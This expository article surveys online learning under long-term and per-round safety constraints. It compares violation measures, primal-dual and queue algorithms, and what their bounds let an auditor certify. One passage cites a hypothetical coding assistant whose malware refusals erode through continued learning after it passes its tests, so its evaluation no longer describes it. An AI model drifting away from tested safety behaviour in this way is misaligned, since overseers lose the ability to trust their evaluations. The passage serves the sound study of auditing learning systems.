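# Online learning under long-term and per-round safety constraints, and what its guarantees tell an auditor

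## A learner with limits, and an auditor who must vouch for it

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory about systems that learn while they act, with no separate training phase. Such a system takes an action, receives some measure of how well the action worked, adjusts and acts again, often for thousands or millions of rounds. Recommendation feeds, ride-matching services and electricity pricing can work this way. Often a budget, a safety margin or a legal rule puts some actions off limits, and the system may have to learn where those limits are from the same data it uses to learn everything else.

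Constrained online convex optimization and safe bandit algorithms, which use feedback on the chosen action alone, both address this problem. Both have theorems that typically bound how far the system will exceed its limit over an entire run, however the system changes during that run. This matters to anyone who must vouch for a changing system, such as an internal auditor or a regulator, because a test shows only how the system behaves on the day of the test.

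A policy is how the learner acts at a given moment, and it may change after every round. The learning rule is the fixed procedure that turns past observations into the next action or policy.

### The protocol

In each round t, from 1 to T, the learner picks an action x_t. It finds out only afterwards what the loss function f_t, which assigns a loss to every action, and the limit, written g_t(x) ≤ 0, were for that round. A positive value of g_t(x_t) measures how far the action broke the limit, and a negative value measures the room to spare. The learner incurs the loss f_t(x_t), the learning rule computes x_{t+1}, and the next round begins. The losses need not come from a stable or benign source. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, even let an adversary see x_t before choosing both functions.

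Suppose a service can send any share x of its work, from 0 to 1, down a fast route without checks. Fast work is cheaper, so the loss is −x. A rule caps the fast share at one half, so the constraint is g(x) = x − 1/2 ≤ 0. The learner does not know the cap at the start. Minimizing the loss alone would lead it to x = 1, but the rule allows at most x = 1/2.

Since the losses can come from anywhere, the theory has no absolute standard of good performance and uses a relative one. The benchmark is the best fixed action that someone could have chosen in hindsight from a stated permitted set. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the benchmark's total loss:

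regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(x*).

In the example, the benchmark x* is 1/2 and its total loss is −T/2. A learning rule is good in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

The same regret figure can describe quite different achievements, depending on the permitted set from which the benchmark is chosen. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) contrasts two benchmarks for limits that are random draws: one meets the limit in every round, and the other meets it only in expectation. The first is chosen from a smaller permitted set, so it is weaker and easier to match.

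Settings also differ in how much the learner sees. Under full feedback it sees all of f_t and g_t, so it knows what every other action would have brought. Under bandit feedback it sees only the outcome of the action it took. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan extended gradient methods to this case in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (2004). Some settings fall in between, such as the spam filter that Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions in the foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), which gets user feedback only on the emails it let through. Feedback on the limit can also be poorer than feedback on the loss. In the work-routing example, full feedback reveals the cap after one round, and so does one exact reading of g if the learner knows that g has slope one. The problem becomes hard when the readings are noisy or the cap moves.

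### Why regret grows like the square root of T

The basic learning rule of the field is online gradient descent. It needs convex losses. Picture a curve that sags like a hanging chain, and a straight ruler that touches it from below at one point: the whole curve lies on or above the ruler. In symbols, with v_t for the slope (gradient) of f_t at x_t,

f_t(u) ≥ f_t(x_t) + v_t·(u − x_t) for every action u.

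So the slope v_t at the chosen action x_t limits how much better any other action u could have been: f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) is at most v_t·(x_t − u).

The learning rule takes a step of size η downhill on the loss it has just seen. If the step leaves the permitted set, the rule moves to the nearest point inside, an operation known as projection. The proof, which Orabona gives in full, tracks the squared distance to the benchmark u. Projection never increases the distance to a point inside the set, hence

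|x_{t+1} − u|² ≤ |x_t − u|² − 2η v_t·(x_t − u) + η²|v_t|².

Putting in the convexity inequality and rearranging gives

f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) ≤ (|x_t − u|² − |x_{t+1} − u|²)/(2η) + η|v_t|²/2.

Now add up all T rounds. The distances cancel in pairs and leave at most D²/(2η), where D is the diameter of the permitted set. If no slope is steeper than L, the last terms add up to at most ηL²T/2. Therefore

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2.

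Small steps increase the first term because the learner moves slowly toward a good decision, and large steps increase the second because each round moves it too far. Setting η = D/(L√T) balances the two terms and gives regret of at most DL√T. In the worst case, no learning rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Suppose the service knows its cap, starts at x = 0 and projects onto the range from 0 to 1/2. For 100 rounds, the formula gives a step of 0.05. The share reaches one half in ten steps, and the regret is 2.75, against a bound of 5. For 10,000 rounds, the regret is 25.25, against a bound of 50, so it grows about ninefold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

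Now suppose the service does not know the cap, ignores g and projects onto the range from 0 to 1. The step for 100 rounds is 0.1. The share reaches 0.5 in round 6, 0.6 in round 7 and 1 in round 11, where it stays. The service's regret against the lawful benchmark is −44.5, an excellent score, but it breaks the limit in 94 of the 100 rounds. Low regret is no evidence of safety, and strongly negative regret is, if anything, a warning. Any useful theorem about a learner with limits must therefore bound the violation as well as the regret.

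### How limits entered the theory

*Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced projected gradient descent for these problems. Its motivating examples were factories and farms, which must commit to a production plan before knowing what their goods will sell for. Orabona credits Geoffrey Gordon with the general framework, in 1999. Zinkevich's learner knows the permitted set and never leaves it. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) studied limits that must hold only on average, and showed that the learner then cannot, in general, attain the best reward in hindsight.

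Most later work takes its idea of a long-term limit from Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), *Trading Regret for Efficiency*. They wanted to reduce computing time, because projecting onto a complicated set is itself an optimization problem, and for some sets of matrices it requires a full eigendecomposition in every round. They therefore let the learner step outside the set in individual rounds, as long as the violations balance out in the long run. For limits that are fixed and known in advance, they obtained regret of order √T and violation of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is a total violation of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round on average, which is equivalent to a fast share of 0.6 where the cap is 0.5. Guarantees in this tradition therefore allow unsafe rounds by design.

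Many of the later bounds rely on Slater's condition, the assumption that some action meets the limit with room to spare. Formally, some action x̂ satisfies g(x̂) ≤ −ε for a margin ε > 0; for random limits, the inequality applies to the expected value of g. The routing example satisfies the condition, since x = 0 leaves a margin of 1/2. Yu and colleagues point out that a leading 2017 algorithm for random limits has a violation bound proportional to √T/ε, so cutting the margin from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the bound fiftyfold. An auditor may have no way to learn ε when the limit is unknown. Yu and colleagues' own algorithm doesn't need the condition and still keeps regret at order √T and violation at order √T log T.

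Research on safe bandits developed over the 2010s with a stricter aim, to respect the limit in every round, at least with high probability. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, connect the field to earlier work on robots and on reinforcement learners that must never enter a fatal state while exploring. In their setting, the learner never observes the limit's value but infers it from noisy losses, because the same unknown parameters govern both. It begins with a small set of actions that are safe under every parameter value it considers possible, and widens the set as its estimates improve. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, start from a single action known to be safe. For the routing service, that would be x = 0, with all work checked. Per-round safety requires some such starting knowledge, since a learner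 without any could break the limit with its first action.

### Auditing the policy or auditing the learning rule

In the earlier example of the service that ignores its cap, an auditor who inspects the policy in round 6 finds a fast share of exactly one half and approves it. The next update moves the share to 0.6. The auditor measured correctly, but the certificate covered a policy that lasted only one round. An auditor who read the learning rule would have noticed that g does not appear in the update, and that nothing would stop the share from rising.

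People who evaluate large AI models worry about the same problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests for refusing to write malware and then keeps learning from users. People who push back against a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so the assistant learns to give way, and after some months the test report no longer describes the system, even though no one has attacked it. The Initiative says that frontier models do not yet learn this way at scale. Its suggestions include detailed logs of updates and limits on drift from the tested state, with automatic re-evaluation when a system drifts too far.

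Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, accept that repeating the test after every update works for traditional online learning, where the tasks are well defined, but they think it impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user. They would rather run such systems through long simulated deployments and forecast how their behaviour will change. They concede that tiny differences in experience may grow until prediction fails, and that the simulations may miss whole regions of behaviour. A theorem that covers every sequence of losses needs no forecast, but it covers only a limit that someone has written as a function g. Writing g is easy for a cap on the share of work that goes unchecked and very hard for "do not help with malware".

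In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) have the owner declare the class of models it may switch to. The auditor then looks for the models in that class that preserve the audited property, such as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The finding still holds after an update if the new model is one of those the auditor identified.

### The case for letting deployed systems learn

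In *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue against freezing reinforcement learners, systems that learn from a reward signal, before release. Freezing every system would avoid the whole difficulty, but they say the best agents never stop learning in deployments where the reward remains visible and the world is too complex for the system ever to find an optimal policy. Users change, equipment wears out, goals shift and the system's own actions alter its surroundings. They exempt cases like checkers, where a program has solved the game and has nothing left to learn.

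Their main examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, handles over 400 million requests a day and completes a cycle of deployment and data collection every one and a half to two hours. Online learning cut the number of suggestions it showed by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. The ride-hailing company Lyft earned more than $30 million a year in extra revenue from a matching system that learns as it runs, though its engineers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Ajarra and Basu note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. If every Cursor cycle produced a new policy, a three-month audit would span more than a thousand policies.

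Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. They argue that conditions change after release, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in and retrain it, and both carry risks. They also read the literature on safe reinforcement learning as evidence that staying safe requires adaptation. They recommend continuous monitoring, and fallback policies for when the learner misbehaves.

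The reply does show that freezing has its own dangers, but not that learning has fewer, and the paper doesn't quantify what a learner might do between two checks. The position also assumes that the learner can trust its reward signal, which the authors admit a failing sensor could corrupt. They list regret bounds for their very general setting as work still to be done. Constrained online learning has such bounds, but for much simpler settings.

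### Three questions for any guarantee

An auditor can start by checking what one of these theorems guarantees about a single round. The gradient descent bound guarantees very little. With a known cap and 10,000 rounds, the routing service's regret bound is 50, and the worst permitted action adds 1/2 to regret each round. The bound alone would therefore allow the service to take that action 100 rounds in a row. A bound on total violation would also allow violations to be concentrated this way, with more serious consequences.

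The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the world. For gradient descent, the losses must be convex, with slopes no steeper than L, and the permitted set must be bounded. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the losses. Other theorems require more, such as a Slater margin, well-behaved noise or an action known to be safe. If such an assumption is false, the violation bound fails without warning.

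An outsider with the code can confirm that each step follows the formula. Without the code, the outsider can still recompute the regret from the records if those contain the full loss functions. Under bandit feedback, the records contain only the losses of the actions taken, which may not be enough to compute the benchmark's total loss, which the regret formula subtracts. No record of past rounds can prove that the next slope will stay below L.

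## Ways of counting a violation

What a theorem guarantees about a single round depends on how it adds the rounds together. Write z_t for round t's constraint value g_t(x_t), and [z]_+ for the larger of z and 0. If several limits apply at once, g_t can stand for the largest of them. The literature uses four totals and one requirement that involves no total:

- Net violation is Σ z_t. Safe rounds offset unsafe ones.
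- Window violation is the largest value of z_s + … + z_t over all runs of consecutive rounds from s to t, or 0 if all those sums are negative.
- Hard violation is Σ [z_t]_+. Nothing offsets an unsafe round.
- The sum of squared violations is Σ ([z_t]_+)².
- Per-round safety means z_t ≤ 0 in every round, either with certainty or with probability at least 1 − δ for the whole run.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) makes the same distinction between bounding the sum of violations and meeting the limits at every time step. A guarantee that holds with 99.9% probability for the whole run is much stronger than one that holds with 99.9% probability in each round. A learner with only the per-round guarantee could still break the limit about 1,000 times in a million rounds.

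The routing service that ignored its cap for 100 rounds has a net violation of 44.5. Its window and hard violations are both 46, because neither subtracts the credit of 1.5 from the first five rounds, when the fast share was still below the cap. The sum of squares is 22.8.

### The ordering

Net violation is at most window violation, which is at most hard violation. The first inequality holds because the whole run is one of the windows. The second holds because replacing any window's negative values with zero, then adding the positive values from all rounds outside the window, gives the hard violation, and neither step can lower the sum. The three totals are equal when no round has a negative value.

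They can also lie very far apart. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, gives the example of the values −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, for an even number of rounds T. The pairs cancel, so the net violation is 0. No window sums to more than 1, so the window violation is 1. Half the rounds break the limit by 1, so the hard violation is T/2. Rearranging the same values changes the window violation:

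| Values over T rounds | Net | Window | Hard | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 alternating | 0 | 1 | T/2 | T/2 |
| −1 for the first half, +1 for the second | 0 | T/2 | T/2 | T/2 |
| +0.1 throughout | T/10 | T/10 | T/10 | T/100 |

The first two sequences have the same net violation, although the second ends with T/2 unsafe rounds in a row. Their window violations differ, because a window can start after the early surplus. A single round is also a window, so the window violation is at least as large as the worst single violation. A window violation of zero therefore means that every round was safe. A hard violation of zero also means this, but a net violation of zero does not.

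### The case against offsetting

Mahdavi and colleagues bounded net violation over the long term. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that individual violations can stay large under such a bound, because rounds with room to spare can cancel them. In their toy experiment, the learner of Mahdavi and colleagues oscillated around the limit, and a later variant stayed at the edge of the larger ball that encloses the permitted set. Yuan and Lamperski's own learner, which reacts only to the positive part of g, followed the limit closely.

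Yuan and Lamperski bounded the sum of squares at order √T, for limits that are fixed and known. Squaring penalizes large violations heavily, but it shrinks any violation below 1, as the last row of the table illustrates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, hard violation is at most the square root of the product of T and the sum of squares. Over a million rounds, a sum of squares of 1,000 therefore allows a hard violation of about 31,600, if the violations are evenly spread. Much less is lost when a bound on hard violation is converted into one on the sum of squares. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* that if no violation exceeds F, the sum of squares is at most F times the hard violation. They therefore treat hard violation as the stricter measure for bounded limits.

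Yuan and Lamperski also bound the violation in every single round, which is rare. The bound is of order T^(−1/6), or 0.1 before constants for a million rounds. It needed a separate proof because a sum of squared violations of 1,000 would still allow a violation of almost 32 in one round. The result requires a smooth limit, a first action within about that T^(−1/6) distance of the permitted set, and a "large enough" T. The last condition makes the result hard for an auditor to apply to a run of a particular length.

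Yi and colleagues object that net violation lets one round with a large margin offset violations in many others, so theorems about it apply only where the limit has a "cumulative nature". They apply to a monthly energy budget, for example, but not to a speed limit. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025), which studies learners that act in episodes, notes that a learner can violate constraints early on and offset those violations later by playing mostly safe policies. A measure built from positive parts prevents this offsetting.

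Developers of language models must likewise choose whether a safety limit applies on average across prompts or to each prompt. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe "safety compensation", in which a model meets the limit on average because overly restrictive answers to some prompts offset unsafe answers to others. They impose the limit on every prompt instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the average because a limit on every sample would require optimizing against the worst possible response, which its authors consider brittle. This objection concerns the difficulty of training, and a model that meets the average limit can still give some users unsafe answers.

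### When offsetting is the right measure

Some resources really can be balanced across rounds, and for these Aggarwal defends window violation, under the name "budget violation". Suppose a battery of capacity R starts full. Overspending draws it down, and underspending recharges it, though never above R. Write Γ_t for the shortfall from full charge after round t. Then

Γ_0 = 0 and Γ_t = [Γ_{t−1} + z_t]_+,

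and the window violation is the largest Γ_t of the run. The battery meets every withdrawal exactly when R is at least that large. A credit line that the borrower repays from later savings works the same way.

The recursion is correct because every window ending at round t is either round t alone or round t added to a window ending at t − 1. The largest sum over these windows is therefore z_t plus the largest sum ending at t − 1, if that was positive, and z_t alone otherwise. The recursion computes this sum, resetting the balance to zero whenever it turns negative.

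For example, suppose five rounds have the values +2, −1, +2, −4 and +1. The shortfall after each round is 2, 1, 3, 0 and 1, so the window violation is 3, and any battery smaller than 3 fails by the third round. The net violation is 0 and the hard violation is 5. The fourth round returns 4 units when only 3 are missing, and the extra unit is lost because the battery is full. Net violation still subtracts that lost unit, so it understates the reserve the system needs.

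An auditor with the true values of z_t can run this calculation as the records arrive, storing only the current shortfall and the maximum so far. Sinha and Vaze, in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, use the same recursion, which comes from queueing theory, for problems that have limits but no losses. Aggarwal accepts that window violation does not suit a setting in which every unsafe action is unacceptable, such as drug dosing, where an overdose cannot be undone.

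### From a total to a count of bad rounds

A bound on hard violation also bounds the number of rounds that exceed the limit by a given amount. Each round that exceeds the limit by e or more adds at least e to the total, so if hard violation is at most B, there are at most B/e such rounds.

Let T be one million and B be √T, which is 1,000. Then at most 10,000 rounds, or 1% of the run, can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. If B is √T times ln T, or about 13,800, the maximum rises to about 138,000 rounds. Yi and colleagues reach order T^(1/4) for fixed, known limits, which would allow only about 316 rounds. None of these bounds restricts when the bad rounds occur. With B at 1,000, all 10,000 could come in a row, or the routing service could reach the same total violation by running 2,000 consecutive rounds without checks.

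A bound on window violation restricts how long a violation of a given size can last, but not how many rounds break the limit. If window violation is at most W, a streak of rounds that each exceed the limit by at least e can last at most W/e rounds, and the average violation over any n consecutive rounds is at most W/n. But if the values alternate between −0.1 and +0.1 for a million rounds, half a million rounds break the limit while window violation stays at 0.1. A bound on net violation restricts only the average over the whole run.

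The figures above leave out the constants that a phrase like "of order √T" hides, and these can be large. Sinha and Vaze state theirs in full:

hard violation ≤ 4GD · ln(2(1 + 2T)) · √T,

where G is the steepest slope of any loss or limit and D is the diameter of the set of actions. In the routing example both are 1. The bound for a million rounds is then about 60,800, which allows some 608,000 rounds over by 0.1. An auditor who receives only the order of a bound does not yet have a number to put in a report.

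### Expected bounds and high-probability bounds

Many theorems bound the expected violation, which is an average over all the runs that chance might have produced, but the auditor has only one run. For a measure that is never negative, such as hard or window violation, Markov's inequality gives a bound that applies to a single run. If the expected value is at most B, the chance of reaching B/δ is at most δ. To be 95% sure, the auditor must therefore multiply B by 20, so the 10,000 rounds over by 0.1 become 200,000. Likewise, an operator who sizes a battery to the expected window violation should expect some runs to drain it.

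Expected net violation is weaker still, because one run can offset another. If half of all runs end 1,000 over the limit and half end 1,000 under it, the expected net violation is zero. Taking the expectation before finding the worst window can also hide violations within a run. If each round is over or under by 1 with equal probability, every window has an expected sum of zero, but the largest window sum over 10,000 rounds averages about 125. Aggarwal's theorem bounds the expected value of this largest sum, which is more demanding than bounding each window's expected sum.

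A high-probability bound applies directly to the single run, except with probability δ. Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, give such guarantees for regret and violation together under random limits, although their violation bound still contains the factor 1/δ. Their claim to be first looks mistaken, because Yu and colleagues credit a 2017 algorithm with high-probability bounds on both, and prove their own at the same order as their expected bounds. The operator of their algorithm sets δ before the run, so an auditor should ask which value the operator chose.

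### Fixed horizons and early stopping

Sinha and Vaze's algorithm needs to know T in advance. Its regret bound tightens if the run stops early, but Sarkar and Sinha note that its violation bound stays at the level for the full T rounds. An auditor might check after 10,000 rounds of a planned million. With G and D equal to 1, no round can violate the constraint by more than 1, because some permitted action lies within distance 1 and no slope is steeper than 1. The total violation so far therefore cannot exceed 10,000, which is already a tighter limit than the algorithm's bound of 60,800.

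The older remedy restarts the algorithm each time the run doubles in length, and discards what it has learned. Sarkar and Sinha avoid restarts and prove a bound that holds after every round t:

hard violation ≤ 8GD · √t · √(ln t + 1) · (ln(ln t + 1) + 1) · ln 4t.

This bound is deterministic, so an auditor can stop whenever the records look alarming and still rely on it. However, its constants are worse. With G = D = 1, the bound is about 1.73 million after a million rounds, although the violation cannot exceed the number of rounds. It first drops below that trivial limit after roughly 4.1 million rounds. The looseness probably comes more from the proof than from the algorithm, which did better than the fixed-horizon version in Sarkar and Sinha's network simulations.

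Bounds on expected violation need more care when an auditor stops because of bad results. Aggarwal's bound for runs of unknown length holds for every "deterministic" horizon, meaning one chosen without looking at the data. Since window violation never falls as a run continues, the bound for the latest possible stopping date still applies to this auditor, but the smaller bound for the actual date may not.

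### One name for three quantities

Papers in this field use "cumulative constraint violation" (CCV) for different totals, so the same CCV rate in two papers can mean different guarantees.

| Work | What "cumulative constraint violation" means | Name for hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | net | hard constraint violation |
| *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* | net | positive cumulative constraint violation |
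| Aggarwal | net, with negative totals set to zero | hard violation, or ICV |
| Yi and colleagues | hard | the same |
| Sarkar and Sinha | hard | the same |
| Sinha and Vaze | hard; window where there are no losses | the same |

Zhang and colleagues add to the confusion by using "per-round violation" for a sum of positive parts over the whole run, which is a total and does not guarantee safety in each round. The formula, unlike the name, shows whether safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. They can if the positive part is taken after summing over rounds, but not if it is taken before.

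## Charging a price for past violations

The oldest algorithms for learning under a long-term limit control net violation by penalizing the learner for breaking the limit, and the main difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty.

A fixed penalty does not reliably enforce a cap. Suppose the routing service incurs a penalty of 0.8 for each unit by which its fast share exceeds the cap. Each unit of fast work reduces its loss by 1, so the service still does best by sending everything down the fast route. A penalty of 1.2 would prevent this, but not if the reduction rose to 1.5. Mahdavi and colleagues proved that, for any fixed penalty, some limit and some sequence of losses make either the regret or the violation of online gradient descent grow in proportion to T.

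The primal-dual method therefore lets the price move. In each round the learner takes a gradient step on the loss plus the price times the limit, and the price then rises or falls with the violation just observed:

x_{t+1} = the nearest permitted point to x_t − η(∇f_t(x_t) + λ_t ∇g_t(x_t)),

λ_{t+1} = [λ_t + μ g_t(x_t)]_+.

Here λ_t is the price, η and μ are step sizes, and ∇ denotes a slope. Optimization theorists call the action the primal variable and the price the dual variable. If the limit is fixed, g_t is the same function every round. If the limit is random, the learner uses the g_t drawn in that round.

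### Twelve rounds by hand

In the routing example the loss has slope −1 and the limit has slope 1, so the share moves by η(1 − λ_t) and the price by μ(x_t − 1/2). Setting both step sizes to 1 keeps the arithmetic short:

| Round | Fast share x | Price λ | Violation g | Average share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
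| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.50 |

The price starts at 0, so the share jumps to 1. Four unsafe rounds raise the price to 2, which lowers the share to 0, and four safe rounds then bring the price back to 0. Round 12 has the same share and price as round 2, so the cycle repeats every ten rounds for as long as the service runs.

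The long-run average share is exactly one half. Net violation never exceeds 1.5 and window violation never exceeds 2, but hard violation grows by 2 every cycle. After 1,001 rounds, hard violation is 200, while net violation is −0.5 and regret is 0.5.

Smaller steps make the swings slower but no smaller. With both steps at 0.01, a natural choice for 10,000 rounds, one full swing takes about 630 rounds, and the share stays above the cap for about 310 consecutive rounds. The service breaks the limit in roughly 5,100 of the 10,000 rounds. Its hard violation is about 1,650, while its net violation never exceeds 140.

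### From a bounded price to a bounded violation

The price update gives a bound on net violation in two lines. Because the update never takes λ_{t+1} below λ_t + μ g_t(x_t), each round's violation is at most (λ_{t+1} − λ_t)/μ. Summing over the run cancels the intermediate prices and leaves

net violation ≤ λ_{T+1}/μ.

A bound on the final price therefore also bounds the net violation. Most work on the method has looked for better ways to keep the price from growing too large.

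Mahdavi and colleagues did it with a regularizer, an extra term that pulls the price down in proportion to its size. Their proof leads to an inequality of the form

regret + (net violation)²/(c√T) ≤ a√T,

for positive net violation and constants a and c. If regret were near zero, net violation could be at most of order √T. But regret can be as low as −FT, where F is the largest possible difference in loss between two permitted actions, and a very negative regret leaves room for a violation of order T^(3/4). The weak exponent thus comes from the case in which the learner profits from breaking the rule.

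They also brought net violation down to zero by having the learner aim at the stricter limit g(x) ≤ −m, with a margin m of order T^(−1/4). Over T rounds the margins add up to order T^(3/4), enough to offset the violation that the basic algorithm might accumulate. Regret also rises to order T^(3/4), because the learner now aims at a worse action. The result requires that T be large enough and that the slope of g not vanish at the stricter boundary. The learner can still break the original limit in individual rounds.

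*Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints* (Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau, 2015) gives a method that lets the operator trade regret against net violation. For a chosen β between 0 and 1, the regret bound is of order T^max(β, 1−β) and the net violation bound is of order T^(1−β/2). Values of β below 1/2 make both bounds worse, so only values from 1/2 upward are useful. The step sizes change from round to round, and the operator need not know T in advance.

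*A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations* (Yu and Neely, 2016) then removed the trade-off for fixed limits that have a Slater margin. The table compares the bounds for 10,000 rounds. It omits constants except in the last row, where the violation is the full bound for the routing example.

| Algorithm | Regret | Net violation |
|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues, basic | √T: 100 | T^(3/4): 1,000 |
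| Mahdavi and colleagues, stricter limit | T^(3/4): 1,000 | 0 |
| Jenatton and colleagues, β = 2/3 | T^(2/3): 464 | T^(2/3): 464 |
| Jenatton and colleagues, β = 3/4 | T^(3/4): 1,000 | T^(5/8): 316 |
| Yu and Neely | √T: 100 | constant: 8 |

### Virtual queues and Slater's condition

Yu and Neely treat violations as work arriving in a queue. The queue is virtual, since it exists only as a number Q in the algorithm, and it plays the part of the price:

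Q_{t+1} = max{−γg(x_t), Q_t + γg(x_t)},

where γ is a scale factor. Violations lengthen the queue and slack shortens it. By the same cancellation as before, net violation is at most Q_{T+1}/γ.

The next action minimizes the sum of three terms: a linear approximation of the latest loss; the constraint function g, weighted by Q_{t+1} + γg(x_t); and a penalty for moving far from x_t. The weight counts the most recent violation twice, once in the queue Q_{t+1} and once in γg(x_t), so the learner reacts before the queue grows long.

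Slater's condition, which says that some action x̂ has g(x̂) ≤ −ε for a margin ε > 0, matters when the queue is long. The chosen action must score at least as well as x̂ on the weighted sum. A long queue puts a heavy weight on the limit, so the chosen action can do this only if it also stays below the limit with some slack. Yu and Neely show that the queue must shrink whenever it exceeds a threshold that includes a term proportional to 1/ε. With no margin, the threshold is infinite and the argument does not bound the queue.

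The resulting bound holds for every T:

net violation ≤ 2G + (½(M² + 1)D² + 2G² + 2LD)/ε.

G is the largest size of g, M the steepest slope of the limit, L the steepest slope of any loss and D the diameter of the action set. (The printed theorem has G² where its proof gives 2G².) In the routing example, G and ε are 1/2 and the other constants are 1, so the bound is 8 whether the service runs for a thousand rounds or a billion. If the margin ε were 0.01, the bound would be 351.

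The operator needs only T and M to run the algorithm, but an auditor needs every constant, including ε, to compute the bound. If the constants are known, Yu and Neely show how to fix a maximum violation in advance and solve for the settings that minimize the regret bound. If T is unknown, restarting the algorithm each time the run doubles in length raises the violation bound to order log T.

The double counting also changes how the learner behaves. With the settings prescribed for 10,000 rounds, the routing service's share starts at zero, climbs by 0.005 a round, reaches one half after 100 rounds, overshoots by 0.0025 and then settles. So a changing penalty doesn't always make the share swing back and forth. But the loss in this example is the same in every round, and the theorem still bounds only the net total.

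### Dropping Slater's condition

In the analysis of the 2017 algorithm for random limits, which Yu and colleagues set out to improve, the only force pulling the queue down is proportional to ε. Their replacement, published in June 2026, supplies another force by forgiving part of the queue in every round:

Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) − R_t.

The price p_t is now an exponential function of the queue. Write S_t for the sum of the squared prices up to round t. The amount forgiven is

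R_t = r_t + 4DL(√S_t − √S_{t−1})/p_t,

where r_t is a small allowance that shrinks like 1/√t, and L now covers the slopes of both losses and limits.

The price formula is chosen to cancel a term in the regret analysis. High prices make the gradient steps large and erratic, which adds at most 2DL√S_T to that analysis. Forgiving R_t lowers the proof's measure of queue length by at least half of p_t R_t. Multiplying p_t by R_t removes the division in the formula and leaves differences of square roots that add up to √S_T, so the products p_t R_t total 4DL√S_T. Half of that total cancels the added 2DL√S_T, and the calculation does not involve ε.

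Forgiven violations still count toward net violation, which equals Q_{T+1} plus the sum of all the R_t. A learner that forgave too much would therefore keep a short queue but far exceed the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that the sum of the R_t stays small enough to keep expected regret at order √T and expected net violation at order √T log T.

With a slightly larger R_t, they also prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

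regret = O(√T + √log(1/δ)) and net violation = O(√T log(T/δ) + log^(3/2)(T/δ)).

For a million rounds, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the leading term of the violation bound by only about a quarter. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the expected regret falls to order log T, but the violation bound stays the same.

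The algorithm needs G, D and L as inputs, but not T or ε. The theorem assumes that each round's limit is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the losses are chosen independently of those draws. So an auditor would have to ask whether customers or competitors can see the limits and react to them. For a fixed limit with a comfortable margin, Yu and Neely's constant bound is still much better.

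### The average policy and the policy in force

All the bounds above concern net violation. If the limit is fixed and convex, they also bound how far the average action can exceed it. The value of g at the average action is at most the average of g over the actions, so the average action exceeds the limit by at most the net violation divided by T. An operator who stops learning after T rounds can deploy that average action and rely on the bound.

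A service that keeps learning never uses the average decision. In the hand-worked example, an auditor who averages the share over any full cycle gets exactly one half, but the service sends all its work down the fast route in four rounds out of ten.

The same gap appears in constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), the standard model for reinforcement learning under limits. The learner now moves through a sequence of states, as a drone does in flight, and each action affects which state comes next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner plays one policy for an episode of H steps, then updates it. The limit requires the policy's expected total safety score over the episode to be at least c, and the episode's violation is c minus that expected total. A policy that meets this limit can still, by chance, have an episode whose actual total falls below c.

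Most modern deep-learning methods for CMDPs use primal-dual updates, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Before their paper, regret theorems for these updates in unknown CMDPs either let safe episodes offset unsafe ones or applied to algorithms too slow for practical use. The older theorems support deploying a "mixture policy", which picks one of the past policies at random. For the routing service, this policy would use a fast share of 1 about 40% of the time.

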